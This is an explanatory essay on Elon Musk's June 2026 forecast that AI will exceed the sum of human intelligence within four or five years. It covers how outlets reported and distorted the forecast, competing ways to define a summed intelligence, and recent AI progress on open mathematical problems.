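# Elon Musk's June 2026 forecast that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in four to five years

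## What Musk wrote in June 2026

Elon Musk is the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he runs xAI, a developer of artificial intelligence (AI). Over the weekend of 20 June 2026 he published two short remarks about the future on X, the social network he bought in 2022. In one he forecast that AI would probably exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in four or five years. In the other he applauded a post by David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that five million humanoid robots could build Manhattan in about six months. Some outlets later attributed Holz's estimate to Musk.

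Most AI forecasts compare AI with a single person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can; Fortune (2022) described it as AI with "the power and flexibility of human intelligence". Musk often uses the term for a higher standard, AI smarter than the smartest human. Superintelligence is higher still and means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A prediction of when AI will be smarter than any one person is a single-human forecast. Musk's June post makes an all-humans forecast, which predicts when AI will surpass the intelligence of all people combined, so the threshold depends on how many people there are.

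The machine side depends on compute, the computing capacity available to train or run AI, usually measured in operations per second. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well, and then to run it for users. The owner of a trained model can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Total machine intelligence, if such a total makes sense, can therefore grow through better models or more chips, and the supply of chips can grow much faster than the human population.

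### Holz's robots

On 20 June Holz wrote that five million humanoid robots working around the clock could build Manhattan in about six months, and that there would be ten billion robots by 2045. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, paraphrased the post as a question: if that is true, what does the world look like in 2045, or in 2100? Ten billion is 2,000 times five million, and more than one robot for every person now alive. On Holz's figures a workforce of that size could put up 2,000 Manhattans every six months, which is presumably why the date is there. (Whether five million robots could build even one is a matter of labour, materials and logistics, and needs its own arithmetic.)

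Musk quoted the post to his followers and added four words: "Amazing abundance for all!"

Musk and Holz had a similar exchange in January 2024, when Holz forecast a billion humanoid robots on Earth in the 2040s and a hundred billion robots across the solar system in the 2060s. Musk replied that it would probably be something like that, as Evans (2024) reported in *Elon Musk Backs Prediction of 1 Billion Humanoid Robots by 2040*. Fox Business, in *Elon Musk says to expect roughly 1 billion humanoid robots in 2040s*, quoted his condition, "provided the foundations of civilization are stable". Musk agreed to a number in 2024, but in 2026, when Holz's figure for the 2040s was ten times larger, he cheered the outcome without commenting on the numbers. It seems fair to say that he endorsed Holz's general picture, but it would be a stretch to treat the six months as his own forecast.

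Musk had already predicted abundance in more detail in an interview, extracts of which he reposted on 11 June. He said that AI and robots would produce so much that they would "run out of things to do for humans", that everyone would receive a "universal high income", and that money would eventually stop being relevant. The interviewer was Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and author who hosts the podcast *Moonshots*. Diamandis also prompted the other remark Musk made that weekend.

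### The reply to Diamandis

Diamandis had posted a short argument that abundance comes from "more minds", not just from "more compute and more energy". He reasoned that people invent more and solve more problems when more of them are free to do so. He wrote that the "ceiling on human genius has always been the size of the human population", along with people's access to tools and resources, and concluded that as humanity moves into space, "we shatter all limitations".

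The reasoning is roughly that inventions come from minds, and that the number of minds able to invent depends on how many people are alive and what share of them have the education, equipment and money to do it. Space has room for more people and more resources for each of them, so on this reasoning it raises the limits on both the population and the share able to invent.

Musk answered with one sentence: "AI probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years."

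*Musk Says AI Could Surpass All Human Intelligence Within Five Years* (Particle.news) dates the reply to 21 June, while some other accounts date it to 22 June. Time zones may explain the difference, because a post made late on Sunday in the United States appears on Monday in India, where several of the outlets that covered it have their offices.

They also disagree about whether Musk was disagreeing with Diamandis. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that he "contested" Diamandis's view, while The CSR Journal, in *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Four Years*, wrote that his comment "aligns" with it. The tone was certainly friendly, and both men expect abundance. Ten days earlier, Musk had replied to another of Diamandis's posts that "Peter's eternal optimism is cool". But the reply has a point only if it is an objection. Diamandis had contrasted compute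 with minds and said that abundance needs minds. Musk's answer amounts to saying that compute will soon supply more of those minds than people do, so the number of people will no longer limit how much the world can invent.

The sentence alone doesn't support that conclusion. If intelligence could be added up like weight, people would still supply half the total on the day AI drew level with humanity, and ten per cent more people would raise that total by five per cent. Population becomes negligible only if AI keeps growing well past that point. At a hundred times the human total, ten per cent more people would add about a tenth of one per cent. Musk's case against Diamandis therefore depends at least as much on what happens after 2031 as on what happens before it.

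A few days earlier, on 16 June, Musk wrote that harnessing "just 1 millionth of the Sun's power for AI" would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity", according to Business Today (2026). The claim holds if intelligence is compared by power consumption. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth of that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. Eight billion human brains at about 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, so the ratio is about 2.4 billion. Even if AI needed a hundred times as much energy as a brain for the same thinking, the ratio would be about 24 million. But Musk gave no timeline, and the comparison assumes that AI turns watts into intelligence at some known rate.

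Musk disagrees with Diamandis about the number of people, but the two men are close on resources and on space as the place to find more of them. Machine minds also need tools and resources. Asked in the same thread whether solar equipment in Earth orbit would be enough, Musk said that the scheme would require manufacturing solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launching them into deep space with a mass driver, a kind of electromagnetic catapult.

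### The wording of the forecast

The sentence has fourteen words, and most of the later argument about it turns on four phrases.

"Probably" means only that something is more likely than not, so Musk could have had 55 per cent in mind or 95. The difference matters to anyone scoring the forecast later, because a miss counts for much more against a forecaster who was nearly certain. Musk does not seem to choose the word very carefully. On 13 June Musk (2026) wrote on X that "Within ~5 years" SpaceX would have "probably ~5 times as many satellites as rest of world", and his answer to Holz in 2024 also began with "probably". The word may be best read as his usual way of marking a guess.

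AI that "exceeds" the sum of human intelligence could be at 101 per cent of that total or at a million times it. It is also unclear whether "AI" means one system or all the AI systems in the world added together. The second reading compares one sum with another and is much easier to satisfy.

Musk doesn't say what unit he would use to add up "the sum of all human intelligence". One X user, quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, called his claim "Possibly true but meaningless", objecting that the intelligence of all mammals already exceeds that of all humans, since mammals include humans and many other animals. "Meaningless" seems too strong, because a sum can mean something once somebody says what to count. But the analogy does show that a bigger total need not bring any new ability, since adding the intelligence of every mouse to the human total would not produce any new theorems.

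Counted from late June 2026, "4 or 5 years" ends between mid-2030 and mid-2031. On a strict reading, Musk predicted that AI would pass the sum of human intelligence within that twelve-month window, which is very narrow for an event that nobody has defined. A more generous reading takes mid-2031 as a deadline, so the forecast would also succeed if AI got there earlier. Musk had already given a similar date in January, when he told Diamandis on *Moonshots* that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

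In the post, Musk did not define intelligence, say how to measure it, or give an argument for the date. That is unremarkable for a one-line reply on social media, but anyone testing the forecast has to supply the missing parts.

In July, Musk told *The Economist* that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years". This was slightly softer than his June wording, which had "probably" instead of "may" and "4 or 5" instead of "around five". Josh Bersin's *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years* quotes the remark along with Musk's next sentence, "There really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", to which he added "apart from being human, perhaps". More important than the softer wording, the second sentence makes a different claim, that AI will beat people at nearly everything, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence.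 Either claim could be true without the other. A very large number of mediocre AI systems might exceed humanity's total intelligence while still failing at tasks that any good surgeon or plumber manages. A single system could also beat every individual at every task but run in too few copies to match the output of eight billion people.

Bersin objected to Musk's exception for "being human." In his view, that is what intelligence is about, so Musk had conceded the main point in passing. This argument depends on a broad definition of intelligence that includes much more than solving problems. Musk appears to mean something narrower, but he has not said what, so Bersin is free to use a different definition.

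### What Musk stood to gain

Both remarks bear on things that Musk's companies sell. The most immediate case is SpaceX, which priced its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on 11 June and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. At $75 billion, it was the largest initial public offering in history. It made Musk the world's first trillionaire, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status*. Musk made his AI forecast nine days after trading opened.

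On the day SpaceX listed its shares, Musk reposted a description of the company by Antonio Gracias, a long-standing investor, who said it was building everything from "energy to compute, to launch to orbital compute". Orbital compute means data centres on satellites. AI would need a vast amount of computing capacity to overtake the whole of humanity by 2031, and SpaceX is raising money on a plan to supply it. The forecast is even more directly connected to xAI, which develops AI models. In March Musk had predicted that xAI would catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within the year and eventually outpace them.

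Holz's robots are relevant to Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Musk announced the project in August 2021, and Fox Business gave an expected price of $20,000. At that price, five million robots would bring in $100 billion, and ten billion would bring in $200 trillion, well above the yearly output of the world economy. That prospect would appeal to Tesla's shareholders whether or not Holz had the company in mind. Phillips (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence*, reported in April that Tesla planned to start producing the third generation of Optimus by the end of the year, and that its shares were trading at 324 times the previous twelve months' earnings. At a more ordinary 20 times earnings, the same share price would require profits about sixteen times as large. Investors who pay that much are betting on businesses that barely exist yet, and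 humanoid robots are one of the main ones.

Particle.news also mentions reports that Tesla has applied to register "Amazing abundance" as a trademark. The filing is unconfirmed, but if Tesla made it, Musk's comment on Holz's post also served as advertising.

None of this is evidence against the date. People who expect AI to transform the economy tend to invest in it, and Musk may have built these companies because he believes such forecasts, rather than the other way around. He also has information about unreleased models and planned data centres that few outsiders have. He cited none of it in June, so readers of the post could not tell whether the four or five years came from inside knowledge or from a general sense of how fast AI was advancing.

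## How news outlets reported the posts

Musk's forecast was fourteen words long, but several of the June reports did not print it. Many of the reports came from technology and business sites in India, and others came from Pakistan, Ukraine and the Gulf. To fill out the story, their writers added Musk's older remarks, parts of Diamandis's post and sometimes ideas that neither man had put forward.

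MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Particle.news quoted the sentence exactly. The Inshorts article *AI will probably surpass sum of human intelligence in 4-5 years* paraphrased it almost word for word and kept "probably". The Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News (2026) did not quote Musk in *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk*, and wrote that he had predicted AI "will exceed" the combined intelligence of all humans. The CSR Journal wrote that AI was "on track" to do so.

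Most of the reports also cut the part of Diamandis's post that Musk was answering. Diamandis had argued that population size limits human genius, and Musk's reply has no obvious point without that sentence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed it. Inshorts replaced it with an ellipsis, so Musk's forecast about AI appeared to answer a remark about space. The CSR Journal quoted only the opening lines, and Dunya News reported Diamandis as saying that progress depends on intelligence, resources and advanced technology, without mentioning population. The cut may be why The CSR Journal thought the two men agreed, because it removed most of what they disagreed about.

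The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Ілон Маск назвав терміни появи ШІ сильнішого за людство* (2026) that, according to Musk, the development of AI depends more and more on access to computing resources and energy. Musk may well believe this, but he didn't write it in his reply. Diamandis had mentioned compute and energy, to argue that abundance needs something more. The editors end the article by calling the forecast a hypothesis rather than a precise prediction. Their reason, that the pace of AI depends on energy, computing resources and data quality, is much the same as the view they had attributed to Musk.

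Some reports also got the date wrong. Digit, an Indian technology magazine, and The CSR Journal both put "within four years" in their headlines, a year short of the forecast's upper limit, although The CSR Journal gave four to five years correctly in its opening sentence. YourStory, an Indian site that covers start-ups, wrote that the post narrowed Musk's earlier window. But he had named 2030 or 2031 in January, and four to five years from June 2026 ends in the same two years. Lokmat Times also carried a news agency report from Davos in January, *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively* (2026), which put the event within five years. The June window is narrower only if it runs exactly from mid-2030 to mid-2031, and Musk probably didn't mean to be that precise.

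### The robots and the slogan

Musk wrote "Amazing abundance for all!" before he made the AI forecast. In a 21 June article, *Tesla Trademarked ‘Amazing Abundance’ for Almost Everything* (2026), Tesla North dated the comment to 20 June. Particle.news reversed the order and wrote that Musk "followed the prediction with the slogan". This small error makes abundance look like a conclusion Musk drew from his forecast, when he was answering two people about different subjects.

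Tesla did apply to register the phrase as a trademark. Tesla North gives the filing date as 19 June, the day before Musk used the phrase on X, and the serial number as 99894747. Tesla North reported in its headline that Tesla already owned the trademark, but the application was still waiting for an examining attorney. Musk had proposed the phrase in December 2025 to replace "sustainable abundance" because he felt the new phrase carried "more joy", and Tesla added it to its mission statement on 21 January.

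Musk's answer to Holz was a company slogan with "for all" added. Dunya News reported it as a forecast, saying that in another post Musk had predicted an era in which the production of goods and services could rise significantly while costs fell sharply. He has said similar things elsewhere, but the post contains nothing about output or costs.

Dunya News then described Tesla's Optimus robot as a key part of this vision, and Tesla North wrote that the post Musk quoted described "the future thanks to Optimus". Holz had written about humanoid robots in general, which other companies also make, and had not named Optimus. Naming it makes an outsider's speculation about a whole industry sound like a Tesla production plan.

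In its full story, NewsBytes, an Indian news site, attributed the idea of robots building a city to the Holz post that Musk was answering. Its short version attributed the idea to Musk. An editor shortening a story about Musk will probably cut the less famous name first, which leaves only Musk to credit with Holz's estimate. The CSR Journal left Holz out and presented "amazing abundance for all" as Musk's own vision of AI-powered robotics.

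Some of these articles may not be independent of one another. Dunya News wrote that Optimus could perform "repetitive, difficult and dangerous tasks" in factories, logistics and construction. The CSR Journal listed manufacturing, logistics and construction, and in the next paragraph wrote of "repetitive, hazardous, and physically demanding tasks". Particle.news, which summarises other outlets' articles, wrote of "repetitive and dangerous tasks". The writers most likely used a common source or reworded each other, so the same claim about the posts in three articles probably shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

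None of these June reports connected the forecast with SpaceX's share sale, although Inshorts introduced Musk as the world's first trillionaire. InternetUA's editors came closest when they complained generally that discussion of AGI often mixes technical achievements with marketing expectations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also mentioned a controversy over xAI's image generator, which users had used to edit images of people, mainly women and children, without their consent.

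### Unnamed experts and X users

Dunya News wrote that "a large number of experts" did not fully agree with Musk, InternetUA cited the heads of large AI laboratories, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East said that experts were divided about what AI will do. None of the three gave names. The CSR Journal cited no experts.

The experts are unnamed, but the weakness of their objections matters more. Dunya News's experts said that scientific and technological barriers remain before AI reaches human level. Musk could agree with that, since the disagreement is over whether five years is long enough to overcome them. The laboratory heads in InternetUA's account expected the transition to AGI to be gradual, but a gradual process can still pass a threshold in 2031. To disagree with Musk's forecast, an expert would have to give a later date or a low probability, or argue that the threshold makes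 no sense. Many researchers have published such estimates, so reporters could have quoted one with little effort.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East collected three replies from X and described the reaction as mixed, though all three were critical. One user wrote that "Intelligence without a soul is not true intelligence." The magazine said a second user, @TechySwift, echoed this, but that user's reply was a comparison with the intelligence of all mammals, which is unrelated to souls.

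The third user, @Clay_phi, objected to Musk's tone: "You guys keep saying this stuff like it's a good thing". The reply accused AI companies of copying the human mind without paying for it, making it run faster and selling it cheaply to employers. The complaint holds only if AI can replace paid work, so @Clay_phi seems to take Musk's technology more seriously than the other two did. None of the three disputed the date. The replies did address parts of the forecast that Musk had left undefined, but three replies picked by a journalist can't show what X users thought in general.

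### The July interview

A larger wave of coverage began on 23 July, when *The Economist* published an interview with Musk by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. Among other things, Musk said that AI "may" exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years. The title of a ten-minute video, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), uses a different prediction, that humans will no longer be in control in ten years. The video's description says that Musk "expects" AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence, which is firmer than the "may" he used in the interview.

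News outlets in at least six countries reported the five-year forecast within a week. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti published *Маск рассказал, когда ИИ станет умнее человечества* (2026) at 11:59 p.m. on the first day. The page attributed three different degrees of confidence to Musk. In the main headline he "allowed" that AI would surpass humanity's combined intelligence, in the summary he was "convinced" that it may do so, and in the page title he simply told readers when it will happen.

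Nwokwu (2026), in *AI Could Surpass Combined Human Intelligence Within 5 Years, Elon Musk Predicts*, gave one of the more careful accounts, for the Nigerian newspaper *Leadership*. She quoted the forecast in full, including its uncertainty and its reference to the sum of human intelligence. She too ended with unnamed AI experts, who objected that current systems fall short of the full complexity of human intelligence, but a forecast about 2031 already assumes that they do. Bersin disagreed under his own name. Drawing on Aristotle, Descartes and Kant, among others, he concluded that intelligence has more to do with judgement and coping with uncertainty than with recalling facts, but he did not address the forecast's date.

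Translators and reporters also altered the relationship between Musk's two main claims, that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence and that it will beat people at nearly everything. Nwokwu quoted them as separate sentences. The Thai version, in RYT9's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026), joins the second to the first with a word meaning "therefore". Sina Finance, in *马斯克预测AI五年内超越人类智力，富足时代与杀手机器人风险并存* (2026), attached the five-year date to both, while Nwokwu wrote that AI would "eventually" outperform people in nearly every field. The Hungarian daily Népszava, in *Elon Musk* (2026), explained that human intelligence here covers knowledge, behaviour, culture and anything else that belongs to the concept. If that definition were Musk's, it would partly explain what he wants to add up, but nothing like it appears in the other outlets' quotations.

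Several reports presented the forecast as a warning. The Thai headline said Musk was warning his readers and used an exclamation mark, though he had told *The Economist* that he had decided to "look on the bright side".

Musk's June and July remarks are easy to confuse because he spoke of "amazing abundance" both times and the dates are nearly the same. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put "in 5 Years" in the headline of its story about the June post, which would also have fitted the July interview. The Nigerian broadcaster Arise TV ran a story titled *AI Will Be Smarter Than All Of Humanity In Five Years*. It reported that Musk, "in a press release on Thursday", had said AI may be smarter than any individual human by the end of the year and smarter than humanity collectively by around 2030 or 2031. *The Economist* published the interview on a Thursday, but Musk gave the 2030 or 2031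 date at Davos in January. Neither occasion was a press release. Davos also fits a Thursday, so this may be an old story rather than a new one that confuses the two occasions.

### What the headlines lost

Many readers see only the headline, and most headlines were less accurate than the articles under them. The table gives non-English headlines in translation.

| Report | Remark covered | Hedge | What AI surpasses | When |
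|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inshorts | June post | "probably" | sum of human intelligence | 4–5 years |
| Particle.news | June post | "could" | all human intelligence | within five years |
| Dunya News | June post | none | human intelligence | soon |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | June post | none | human intelligence | in 5 years |
| The CSR Journal | June post | none | human intelligence | within four years |
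| InternetUA | June post | none | humanity | no date |
| RIA Novosti | July interview | "allowed" | humanity's combined intelligence | in 5 years |
| Nwokwu | July interview | "could" | combined human intelligence | within 5 years |
| Ingham | July interview | none | human intelligence | within five years |
| Népszava | July interview | none | humanity's total intelligence | within five years |
| Sina Finance | July interview | none | human intelligence | within five years |
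| RYT9 | July interview | none | humans | in 5 years |
| Bersin | July interview | none | human intelligence | in five years |

Only four of the thirteen outlets kept any hedge. Those four and Népszava also kept the idea that Musk was referring to the sum of human intelligence. Most of the others used "predicts", "believes" or "says", which showed that the claim was Musk's opinion. But they did not show how sure he was, because "will", unlike "probably", leaves no room for being wrong.

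The gap between headline and quotation is wider for July, because "may" commits a speaker to hardly anything. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026), an article in the British magazine *Business Matters*, quotes "may exceed" in its first line, directly under a headline with "will". If AI has not surpassed human intelligence by the end of 2031, the headline will be wrong, but the quotation will still be defensible. "Within" also makes the headline stricter, since "around five years" could include a sixth.

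Dropping "the sum of", by contrast, weakens the forecast. Most people would read "AI will surpass human intelligence" as a forecast about a single human, and Musk's date for that was much earlier, the end of 2026 in the remarks that Arise TV reported. Someone who read only Ingham's headline would think Musk several years more cautious than he is. The same confusion affects her advice to small firms, where she writes that if Musk is even roughly right, their AI tools are "on a five-year path to eclipsing the people using them". A firm with twelve employees would want to know when AI can do the work of those twelve, and it can't learn that from a date for overtaking eight billion people.

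## What "the sum of all human intelligence" could mean

Adding up the intelligence of eight billion people requires a unit, and IQ points don't work because their sum has no meaning. IQ began as a ratio, proposed by the psychologist William Stern, of a child's mental age to the child's real age. Multiplied by 100, this ratio gave a score of 120 to a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old. Modern test makers instead set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15. A person who scores 115 has done better than about 84 per cent of people, but doesn't have 15 per cent more intelligence than a person who scores 100.

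Adding up everyone's IQ scores anyway gives a world total of 800 billion. If everyone became twice as good at every test, the test makers would reset the average to 100 and the total would still be 800 billion. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter rejected IQ for machines on similar grounds in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A score that only compares a machine with a group is of little use, they argued, when some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group changes every year.

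### Groups are not totals

A better unit would not solve the whole problem, because people do much of their thinking together. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a group version of general intelligence, the single factor psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In one study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. In the other, 152 groups of two to five did the same tasks, and some groups did five additional tasks.

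Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, so one number, the "c factor", could describe much of a group's performance. Woolley and colleagues found that the c factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (about 0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (about 0.19). Average intelligence accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences between groups. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared the talking evenly.

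Other psychologists have challenged this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups and turn-taking made no clear difference. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general group factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

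The dispute has limited bearing on Musk's sum. Bates and Gupta's result would mean that clever members make a clever group, but not that a group of five has five people's worth of intelligence. Members duplicate some of each other's thinking, and some of it cancels out, as when two good lawyers argue opposite sides of a case. Experiments on groups of two to five also provide very little evidence about eight billion people, who depend on libraries, universities and markets to combine what they know.

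### Three readings

The phrase can still mean something definite if somebody says what to count.

On a capacity reading, AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence when the world's AI chips can carry out more operations per second than all human brains together. That is, C > N × b, where C is the chips' total operations per second, N is the number of people and b is the number of operations per second that one brain is equivalent to. Demographers know N quite well and analysts can estimate C from chip sales, but estimates of b differ by many orders of magnitude.

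The work reading compares the intellectual work that AI systems do in a year with the work that people do. AI has passed humanity if people would need more hours to redo AI's work by hand than they spent on intellectual work that year. An hour counts only if somebody would have paid a person to work it. Without this condition, a single chip would have passed humanity long ago. A chip that does a billion additions a second matches ten billion clerks who need ten seconds for each, which is more clerks than there are people.

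The problem reading compares the difficulty of the problems that AI and humanity can solve. AI passes humanity when AI systems, without human help, can solve every intellectual problem that humanity could solve if it organised itself to, and some that it couldn't. Both sides need the same deadline, say ten years, because either could solve far more with unlimited time. This is the most demanding reading because it compares AI with humanity at its best organised, which it rarely is.

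Musk's wordings fit different readings. In a 2024 conversation with the investor Nicolai Tangen, he forecast that the "total amount of, sort of, sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed all humans, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk thinks we'll have AI smarter than any one human*. This phrase fits the capacity reading and comes closer than his others to naming a unit. "Sentient" normally means able to feel, but he presumably meant chips that do something like thinking rather than tasks such as streaming video. His comparison between the Sun's power and the intelligence of humanity also fits the capacity reading, but uses watts instead of operations.

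Musk has also spoken of AI that can do "what all humans can do combined". "Can do" suggests ability, so the problem reading fits best, although the phrase could also mean an amount of work. "Smarter than all humans combined" fits the problem reading too, because a crowd doesn't become smarter just by getting bigger.

The June post is harder to match to one of the three readings. "Sum" suggests a quantity, which rules out the problem reading if Musk chose the word carefully. He was also answering a post about people who are "free to invent, create, and solve", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quoted it, which points to the work reading. He may not separate the three at all. It is a big assumption that more computing capacity reliably produces more useful work and that more work reliably solves harder problems, but if both are true, AI will eventually pass humanity on every reading,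 and the choice of reading affects only the date.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and the differences between them show where the assumption could fail. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing system in many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

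Speed helps most under the work reading. A mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a person does 10,000 person-years of work in a year, so 800,000 such minds would match eight billion people. Bostrom defines collective superintelligence by performance rather than headcount, although the term sounds like Musk's sum. Eight billion chatbots that each answer a separate customer might satisfy the capacity reading without being a collective superintelligence. Quality matters for the problem reading because some problems may need an idea that no number of ordinary minds would have. Bostrom also argued that any one of the three kinds could eventually build the technology for the other two. If so, AI might meet the readings at different dates but eventually meet them all.

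Legg and Hutter tried to put all intelligence on a single scale. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is any game, puzzle or task that a computer could simulate, and it sends the agent observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased will change strategy. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

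K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the total, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The score covers every environment, so the chess computer Deep Blue, which can play only chess, scores very low.

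The weights in the formula add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. The average person seems certain to score more than one eight-billionth, because simple games carry so much weight. If so, the scores of all eight billion people add up to more than 1, and no AI could exceed the literal sum of human intelligence on this scale.

A fairer comparison treats humanity as one agent. The definition allows this because it sets no limits on what goes on inside an agent, so eight billion people acting together can count as one. This version is close to the problem reading, but it gives more weight to breadth than to difficulty. It also ignores thinking time, since the environment waits for each move. Extra copies of an AI or faster chips therefore improve its score only if they lead to better moves.

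Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposed estimating it by running agents on a large random sample of programs. This is a test for algorithms, however, and would be hard to give to humanity. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do, but they suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

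The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. A 30-bit environment has about a thousandth of the weight of a 20-bit one, and a realistic description of running a hospital would need vastly more bits than either. An AI could therefore overtake humanity on this scale mainly by being better at very simple games.

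### Some hard cases

Imaginary cases show how far apart the readings are. The table gives a rough verdict on whether each group or mind exceeds humanity.

| Case | Capacity reading | Work reading | Problem reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion copies of one average mind | No, about an eighth | Possibly | Probably not |
| One mind that outdoes every specialist, at human speed | No | No | Only on some problems |
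| All mammals, including people | Yes | Hardly | No |

If a billion copies of an average person never slept, each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time worker. Together they would equal about 4.4 billion full-time workers, more than the number of people who have jobs. But they would all have the same blind spots, so if one copy couldn't find a proof, the next million might well fail in the same way. They could do better by studying different subjects and dividing up the work, though much would then depend on how well they cooperated.

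The brilliant single mind, by contrast, would do well on problems that need one very good idea but struggle with those that need a large amount of work. A design project that takes 3,000 specialists ten years contains 30,000 person-years of work, so a mind ten times as productive as each specialist would still need 3,000 years. A real AI would probably not remain a single mind for long, because its owner could run many copies of it. Total computing power would then matter a great deal, but only because someone had already built such a capable system.

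The mammal example comes from the X user who called Musk's forecast meaningless. The objection seems right against the capacity reading but is much weaker against the other two. Nobody would pay a person to do most of what mice do with their brains, and AI systems, unlike mice, can read and build on one another's results.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers a test of the problem reading, because its open problems are ones humanity has not yet solved and there is usually no dispute about whether a proof is correct. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been resolved by mathematicians and AI. They resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

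Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage of reflecting what mathematicians chose to write about, not what an AI company chose to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announced AI solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", since companies don't disclose how many problems their systems tried. With a list of 100 problems, readers can calculate the share that AI has solved, though not the share of attempts that succeeded.

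AI, alone or with people, seems to account for roughly 30 or more of the 32. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of the problems in 34 years, so without AI one would expect them to resolve about half a problem in six months, or two at their record pace. djbinder credits the recent wave partly to AI alone and partly to people with heavy AI assistance, and the two are hard to separate. For example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November while working with the company's internal Claude models.

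An older estimate supports this. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia, last updated in 2020, and found that half of all notable conjectures remain open after about 100 years. That implies about a third of a problem solved every six months on a list of 100. If the recent pace continued, half the list would be solved in about eleven months. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its figure, but they would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large.

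The evidence doesn't suggest that AI merely searches for counterexamples, which can settle a conjecture without much insight. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21 per cent, among the 372 problems covered by the papers OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the 372 were about 9 per cent of the total. The papers fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent.

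The results of Adamczewski and Bloom's own test look much less impressive. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from 652 open ones associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI models each had a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. But people had solved none of the 68 either, so the low score doesn't put AI below humanity. It does show that GPT-6 Astra could not solve hard problems on demand for a few hundred dollars each.

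On the problem reading, AI has arguably already passed humanity on famous open problems in mathematics, four or five years ahead of Musk's date. One reason for caution is that mathematicians mostly work alone or in small groups on whatever interests them, and might have solved many more of these 100 problems if they had coordinated. People also helped with some of the AI solutions, but this reading requires AI to work without them. Finally, mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas testing a new drug takes years of trials in patients.

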